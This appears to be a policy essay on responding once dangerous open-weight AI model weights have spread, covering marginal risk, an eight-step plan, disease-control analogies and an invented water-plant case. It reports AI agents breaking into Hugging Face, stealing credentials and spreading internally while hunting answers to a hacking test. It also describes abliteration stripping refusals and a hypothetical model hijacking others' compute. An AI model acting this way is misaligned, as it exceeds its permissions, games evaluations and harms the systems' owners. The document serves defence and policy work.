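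AI adds a newer problem. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening programs failed to recognise many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the programs' makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. Nobody had made the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful. The study is also a good example of lead time in biology, because the defenders repaired their software, the part they could repair quickly, before the method was public.

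If a pathogen does spread, surveillance determines how soon anyone notices. Many countries test sewage for viruses, which can reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up. Most programmes look for known pathogens and could miss an unfamiliar one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample would be better at finding new threats, but it costs more. Under the International Health Regulations, countries have to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. The organisation has few ways to compel a government to report, and the United States left it in January 2026.

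Vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses would help most with an unknown threat, since researchers could develop them in advance. Governments have to pay for much of this work because a company can't count on selling a vaccine for a disease that does not exist yet. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus more quickly than any other type.

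### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Supporters of open weights often argue that defenders need them too, and their best example is the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. According to Hugging Face, the AI agent behind the attack uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets. The agent then used many short-lived computing environments to collect passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

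The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort important alerts from routine ones, detected the break-in. The staff then had to search a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. The closed models they tried first did not help, because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

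The staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems during the analysis. The company advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

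Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials, as any company following the NIST guidance would. GLM-5.2 did not fix anything by itself, and all the systems repaired were Hugging Face's own. Hugging Face's business also depends on open-weight models, though the company said the episode is not an argument against safety measures on closed models.

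Hugging Face published its account without knowing which model had attacked it. Fortune (2026) later reported that the intruders were OpenAI's models, which were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. So in this case an open-weight model helped the defender against closed ones. This is little evidence of how often the reverse happens, and the NCSC's report suggests that it is common.

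### Whether open weights help defenders

Tse and colleagues list defence among the benefits of open weights. Defenders can adapt a model, run it on their own infrastructure for vulnerability research and incident response, and depend less on a few closed providers. The Hugging Face case supports most of this. Closed developers could meet part of the need by giving verified security teams access to a version with fewer filters, and Project Glasswing does something similar for selected organisations. But that would not help a team whose data must stay on its own systems, or a small company that has not yet been verified.

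The argument is weaker for finding flaws in other people's software. An attacker can exploit a usable flaw the same day they find it, while a defender has to confirm it, report it, wait for a fix and hope that everyone installs it. Glasswing shows that a good closed model can already find flaws much faster than maintainers can deal with them, so giving everyone a similar open model would mostly add to the backlog. The open model would do more good if maintainers used it to check reports and write fixes, which are the slow steps.

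Tse and colleagues also list what they call societal resilience among four things a developer should consider when deciding how much risk a release may carry. On that view, publishing the same weights could be reasonable when most water companies install updates within weeks and reckless when they take years. A developer would therefore have to know something about the state of water companies, but few of these companies publish how quickly they repair their systems.

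## A response plan without eradication or recovery

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a published model can warn people, ask hosting platforms to remove the file and help likely victims protect themselves. It also needs to know which of these to do first, who has the power to do them and when to stop. Two published frameworks cover parts of this, but the rest has to be inferred.

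### What the existing frameworks cover

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was an early attempt to apply cyber incident response to AI models. A deployment correction is a restriction a developer places on a model already in use. The developer can block certain users, limit how many answers the model gives per hour, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down. The paper's process is much like NIST's old cycle. Its four stages are preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery with follow-up.

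All of this depends on the developer controlling access. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at 1 a.m. to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that something is hacking the service. The team shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, which its playbook allows.

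Nobody can do that to weights on other people's machines. O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude open-source models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". They advise developers to look for alternatives to open release, and they leave theft to security experts. Both approaches apply before the weights get out.

The distinction between containment and remediation is still useful. Suppose someone uses a closed model to design a pathogen and circulates the design. The developer can no longer contain that design, but it can retrain the model so that the next person doesn't get one. If the weights have been released, the developer can't retrain the copies other people already have.

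The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues sorts open-weight models into a green zone (publish), a yellow zone (publish in stages or to selected users) and a red zone (suspend the release). One sentence covers a model that moves into the red zone after publication, when mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses". The framework does not specify who reclassifies the model, who responds, in what order, or when the response ends.

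Other parts of the paper suggest what such a response might include. Hosting platforms could check users' identities and monitor how people use models. Developers could trace public derivatives, share early warnings, and study the abuse of similar closed models for clues about what people are doing with downloaded ones. Tse and colleagues also cite proposals for developers to prepare emergency plans, and they leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

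Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found the model could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic also found that, in a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone. In early October Hugging Face removed a derivative whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber" (abliteration removes the part of a model that produces refusals). Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed on the site, and Hugging Face did not explain why it treated the two differently.

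Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed for unauthorised access. A model that never refuses is not necessarily designed for that, so GLM-5.3 may not belong in the red zone. But if a model did belong there, removing only the copies with the most incriminating names would achieve very little.

### Eight steps

The plan below is one way to fill in an "ecosystem-level response". It assumes that some copies will survive indefinitely.

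| Step | Inputs | Decision | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify | How the weights got out, and who may have them | Can responders still account for every copy? | A declared incident, marked "not recoverable" if the answer is no |
| 2. Estimate spread and worst-case capability | Download records, public derivatives, hostile fine-tuning tests | Who could use the model, and for what? | A dated estimate with a range |
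| 3. Judge marginal risk | Tests of rival models, forecasts of the next equivalent one | How much harm does this release add, and for how long? | Extra harm per month, and a number of months |
| 4. Warn exposed sectors | A list of likely targets and what each can do | Whom to tell first, and in how much detail? | Private warnings, then a public notice |
| 5. Limit use | A list of platforms, model-serving companies and cloud providers | Which limits are worth their cost to lawful users? | Removals and customer checks, each with an expiry date |
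| 6. Strengthen targets | The weaknesses that the model exploits in tests | Which systems to fix or disconnect first? | A repair schedule and the share completed |
| 7. Monitor | Attack reports, new derivatives, abuse of similar closed models | Has the danger grown or moved? | Monthly figures and revised estimates |
| 8. Review | The figures, compared with end conditions set in advance | Continue, change or stop? | A published decision and the date of the next review |

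Classification should take an hour at most. If one thief may have the only stolen copy, responders try to retrieve it first. If the public has had access, they label the incident "not recoverable", a category from NIST's 2012 guidance, and go on to the next step. They do this so that they don't spend the first week on takedowns without contacting the likely victims.

To estimate the worst case, testers have to modify the model as an attacker would, because tests of the published version show only the minimum risk. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user: ordinary people who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with one good machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's. If a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary people can download it. Responders therefore need to know early whether anyone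 has published a modified version, because this could quickly multiply the number of possible attackers.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest sending warnings through existing cybersecurity channels. A developer can alert CISA and the information sharing and analysis centres, where companies in one industry tell each other about threats. The paper also suggests that developers notify their own customers, starting with those whose safety depends on the model. With released weights, the people who most need a warning may never have used the model, so the developer has to start by identifying possible targets.

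The steps can overlap. A cyber agency can tell water companies to take login pages off the internet before anyone has estimated the marginal risk, because that is good advice whatever the estimate turns out to be. Limits on use should usually wait for the estimate, since they burden lawful customers.

### How much harm a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. If a criminal could get the same phishing email from a closed chatbot, an open model that writes it adds little risk.

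*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the paper's six-step method. An analyst specifies the threat, works out the existing risk without open models, and examines the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly measured the added risk. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which benefit from open models, but someone who wanted to restrict open models could use the method equally well.

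The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in its 2024 report on open-weight models. The report's *Public Safety* chapter concluded that the marginal risk was unclear for both cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones. It argued that weapon designs may not be the main obstacle, because someone still has to obtain materials and make the weapon. It also stated that no model at the time, open or closed, helped more with these weapons than information already on the internet. For cyberattacks, it suggested that models might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and similar deception.

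That last finding is out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still describes the added risk of open models compared with closed ones as unclear.

Later work has made the comparison more practical. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's account of its tests on gpt-oss, explains that the company gave more weight to added harm than in earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene afterwards. OpenAI compared its maliciously fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 but did not fine-tune those models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.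 Similarly, we cannot tell how much GLM-5.3 added from its 12% exploit rate without the score of the best open model before it.

Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only a simplified evaluation. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any major change in training, tools or release method.

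After a release, responders can use marginal risk to choose between measures. Suppose a published model adds 2 units of harm a month, and another developer will publish an equivalent model in five months anyway. The release then adds 2 × 5, or 10 units of harm. The attacks may continue after that, but they would have happened without this release.

Now suppose that customer checks aimed at this model prevent a quarter of the extra harm. That is 2.5 units over the five months, after which attackers can switch to the other model. Even a perfect ban on the first model would prevent at most 10 units. Repairs that prevent only half a unit a month, but work against every similar model for two years, would prevent 12. The sooner an equivalent model is likely to appear, the more of the effort should go into repairs.

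### When small increases add up

Judging each release by its marginal risk can hide a large total. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases can compound even if each seems acceptable. Suppose developers publish one model at the start of each month, each adds half a unit of harm a month to what was possible before, and the limit for a single release is one unit a month. No release breaks the limit, but by the twelfth month the models together add 6 units a month, and the total for the year is 39 units.

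Every developer can also use the comparison to blame the others. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each expects the other to publish a month later. Each calculates that its own release adds only one month's worth, or 2 units, so both publish. If both had held back, the next equivalent model would have been five months away, and together they would have prevented 10 units.

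Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release, but they set no schedule or limit. One remedy would be to require developers to stay under a limit for each of two baselines, the best model available today and the best available on a fixed date, such as a year ago. Someone would still have to choose the limits, and a developer abroad could ignore them.

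### Who could lead, and what they lack

The next table suggests who could lead each step. It also separates what comes from published work from what is inference.

| Step | Possible lead | Authority that is missing or doubtful | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify | The developer, or a regulator if the developer refuses | A US regulator's power to declare an incident over a lawful release | NIST's old category; using it for a lawful release is inference |
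| 2. Estimate | A government testing body, such as the UK's AISI | Power to demand download records and earlier test results | Tse and colleagues on worst-case tests; the estimate of spread is inference |
| 3. Judge | The same body, with experts on the threatened sector | An agreed baseline and limit | Kapoor and colleagues; the monthly calculation is inference |
| 4. Warn | A national cyber or health agency | A general duty on US developers to report such discoveries | O'Brien, Ee and Williams; starting from possible targets is inference |
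| 5. Limit use | Platforms, model-serving companies and cloud providers | Power to order quick removals, and any power abroad | Tse and colleagues; the expiry dates are inference |
| 6. Strengthen | Sector regulators and the owners of the systems | Power to require repairs, and money for small owners | Bernardi and colleagues on adaptation; the order of repairs is inference |
| 7. Monitor | The agency that issued the warnings | A duty on victims to report signs of AI use | Tse and colleagues on indirect signals; the monthly figures are inference |
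| 8. Review | A body that did not run the response | Power to end or renew emergency measures | NIST's post-incident review; the end conditions are inference |

Developers are badly placed to make the classification alone, because declaring an incident may damage their reputation and sales. They also disagree about what is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Opus 4 with DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025 with a warning that it might help with biological and other weapons. R1 scored higher on general tests, but those tests don't measure help with weapons. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous, but without a common standard, nobody outside the companies could tell.

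The US government may know little about an open-weight model before an incident, since its voluntary review apparently excludes such models. According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the White House had no plans in August 2026 to publish the review's rules. The EU is somewhat better prepared. Bengio and colleagues note that companies that signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office.

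Responders also lack a list of a model's lawful users. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to three people cited in a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule is meant to discourage reliance on Chinese technology without new restrictions. Like the AI bill of materials that the House committees proposed, the disclosures would help responders find lawful users of a flawed model, but only if the model was Chinese.

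### What to aim for instead of "restored"

Public health has long dealt with problems that persist. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (1998), Walter Dowdle named several degrees of success against disease. The third column of this table extends his terms to released weights.

| Term | Meaning for an infectious disease | Equivalent for a released model | Does the work have to continue? |
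|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate efforts reduce it to a "locally acceptable level" | Attacks that the model makes easier stay below an agreed level | Yes |
| Elimination | No cases in a defined area | No such attacks in one country or sector | Yes |
| Eradication | No cases anywhere, permanently | No such attacks anywhere, permanently | No |
| Extinction | The germ no longer exists, even in a laboratory | No copy of the weights exists | No |

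For released weights, what a cybersecurity team calls eradication would be closer to what public health calls extinction. Public health has not achieved extinction even with smallpox. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold the virus. People are safe because those stocks are guarded and nobody is catching the disease. Weights on unknown private drives are not guarded, so control is the realistic aim for a generally capable model. Elimination may be possible if the model is dangerous to only one kind of system and everyone in a country who owns such a system can fix it.

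People who manage established invasive species also aim for control. Sea lampreys, a parasitic fish, spread through the Great Lakes of North America in the first half of the 20th century and devastated the trout. Since the late 1950s, the US and Canadian governments have treated rivers with a chemical that kills lamprey larvae. Lamprey numbers have fallen by around 90% in most areas, but not to zero. They rose again when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the treatments.

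The Great Lakes programme judges its success partly by counting lamprey wounds on trout, and in most of the lakes the target is no more than five fresh wounds per 100 large trout. Responders to a model release could likewise measure the condition of possible victims, which they can observe much better than the number of copies. The comparison is too pessimistic about old models, which eventually offer attackers little that newer ones don't, whereas lampreys are as harmful as they were 70 years ago. It also understates the danger from attackers, who deliberately look for the least protected victims, as lampreys do not.

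For a model that is good at attacking water companies, the end conditions might be:

| What responders measure | Level at which they would call the harm controlled |
|---|---|
| Share of the population whose water company has made the recommended fixes | At least 95% |
| Time to regain control of a plant in unannounced exercises | Under 12 hours in nine out of ten |
| Successful attacks of the kind the model makes easier | None for 12 months |

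The 12-month figure assumes that successful attacks happen independently, at an average of *r* a month. The chance of seeing none in *t* months is then exp(−*rt*), which falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one every four months, responders therefore need 12 months (3 × 4) without a successful attack. A single month without one would be very weak evidence. Real attacks come in clusters, so the true uncertainty is larger.

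Responders should agree on the levels before an incident, or at least before the first figures arrive. Otherwise an agency under pressure to finish could decide that whatever it has achieved is acceptable. The response also should not end just because an equivalent model becomes available. The first model's marginal risk would then be zero, but the water companies would be in just as much danger.

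### An invented case

Suppose a developer lawfully publishes a model on March 1. Three weeks later, two university researchers tell the developer that they spent $2,000 fine-tuning it, and that the fine-tuned version took control of a simulated water plant in seven out of ten attempts. The best earlier open model had succeeded in one out of ten.

**Day 1.** The developer's security chief finds 400,000 downloads and 60 public derivatives, so within the hour she marks the incident as not recoverable. She removes the file from the company's website, asks the main platforms to hide it for a week, calls the national cyber agency and asks the researchers to keep their method private for now. She does not yet know whether the researchers are right. If they are wrong, the company can put the file back, having lost a few days of downloads.

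**Week 1.** A government testing body repeats the experiment and succeeds in six out of ten attempts. It finds no published version trained for these attacks, so for now attackers would have to fine-tune the model themselves. Its experts estimate 2 units of extra harm a month for five months.

On the third day, the agency privately warns the country's 1,200 water companies to take remote logins off the internet, require a second person to approve changes to chemical dosing, and practise running their plants by hand. The warning leaves out the fine-tuning method. A recipient posts it online two days later, and the agency publishes its own notice that evening. The large platforms agree to keep the model off their sites, but one abroad refuses. Cloud providers agree to 90 days of extra customer checks. A hospital uses the model to write appointment letters, and nobody asks it to delete its copy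 because doing so would take effort and protect no one.

**Month 3.** Companies serving 78% of the population, or 45% of all companies, have made all three changes. The small companies are behind, so the agency is sending engineers to help them. In the fifth week, someone published a version of the model trained for attacks. The platforms removed it within two days, but people had already copied it, so the testing body now assumes that criminals with little skill can use the model. There have been four known attempted attacks, one of which stopped a town's pumps for nine hours until the staff got them running by hand.

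The customer checks are due to expire. Cloud providers have used them to refuse 31 orders, 27 of them from students and small businesses. The agency cannot show that refusing the other four prevented anything, so it lets the checks expire.

**Year 1.** Another developer published an equally capable model in August, about when the experts had expected. The platforms then dropped their special rules for the first model because the rules no longer served a purpose. The water companies' changes work against both models and now cover 96% of the population. The exercises have gone well enough to meet the second condition. But another attack succeeded in the fourth month, so only eight months have passed without a successful attack. The agency reports that the harm is not yet under control and schedules the next review for four months later.

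The researchers fine-tuned the model on manuals for industrial equipment. In its review, the developer finds that its testers never did this before release. It adds the test for its next model, but the first model is still on thousands of computers.

### Could the plan excuse a reckless release?

A developer might argue that publishing a dangerous model is tolerable because a response plan exists. O'Brien, Ee and Williams similarly worry that competition could tempt companies with closed models to play down risks before release and rely too much on corrections afterwards, though they found evidence on both sides.

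Tse and colleagues recommend that developers count societal resilience when they set their risk thresholds. If developers do this and a government pays to protect water companies, the developers can then publish more dangerous models without crossing the threshold, and the public may end up no safer than before.

Refusing to make a plan would not prevent this, and leaks, thefts and releases from other countries would still happen. A better safeguard is to give developers credit for a measure only after someone has tested it. For example, a developer could count warnings as a protection only if an exercise had shown that most water companies received them and acted within a week. Governments could also charge developers for the response. A company that expected a $40 million bill would have a good reason to test its model more thoroughly. But the bill would not deter a thief, and a small non-profit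 developer could not pay it.

### Could a warning help attackers?

Criminals can learn from a public warning which model to download and what to attack. The agency in the invented case reduced this risk by warning water companies privately and describing the fixes but not the attack method. Özcan and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could play a similar role by turning classified findings into guidance that doesn't expose the weaknesses.

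Such secrecy will not last long. If each of 1,200 recipients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the warning on a given day, the chance that nobody leaks it that day is about 30% (0.999^1200). Responders can expect a day or two of secrecy, which is enough time for the largest companies to disconnect their logins but not for everyone to do so. They should have the public notice ready when they send the first private message.

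Criminals may also know already. The name of the GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed made its purpose clear, so silence would not have hidden it from anyone searching for such a model. Silence can also slow the response, as it did when Microsoft released an update in March 2017 without explaining it.

The argument for secrecy is stronger in biology. A hospital that learns of a new way to make a virus may be unable to do anything about it for months. Responders could limit the details to the few organisations that can act on them, such as DNA manufacturers and vaccine developers, and tell the public only that they are investigating a risk.

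### Could emergency limits become permanent?

In July 2026, American technology companies that use and build open-weight models, including Nvidia, Palantir and Meta, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on these models. They said such restrictions would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories have a commercial interest in the matter, as do the developers of closed models.

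An expiry date is the obvious protection. Each limit could end after 90 days unless a separate body finds evidence that it is working. It could also apply only to a named model and its derivatives, so that an agency cannot use it against open models in general. It could end automatically once an equivalent model is public, since attackers would then have an alternative.

This leaves a loophole. If an equivalent or better open model appears every few months, an agency could declare a new emergency each time and keep its special powers indefinitely. The government would then be regulating open-weight models permanently, and it should ask the legislature for a law.

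Ending measures too early is also a risk, as the return of the lampreys during the pandemic showed. But most of the measures that need to last longest don't restrict anyone's use of a model. For example, a second approval for chemical dosing can stay in place for decades without affecting anyone who runs the model lawfully.
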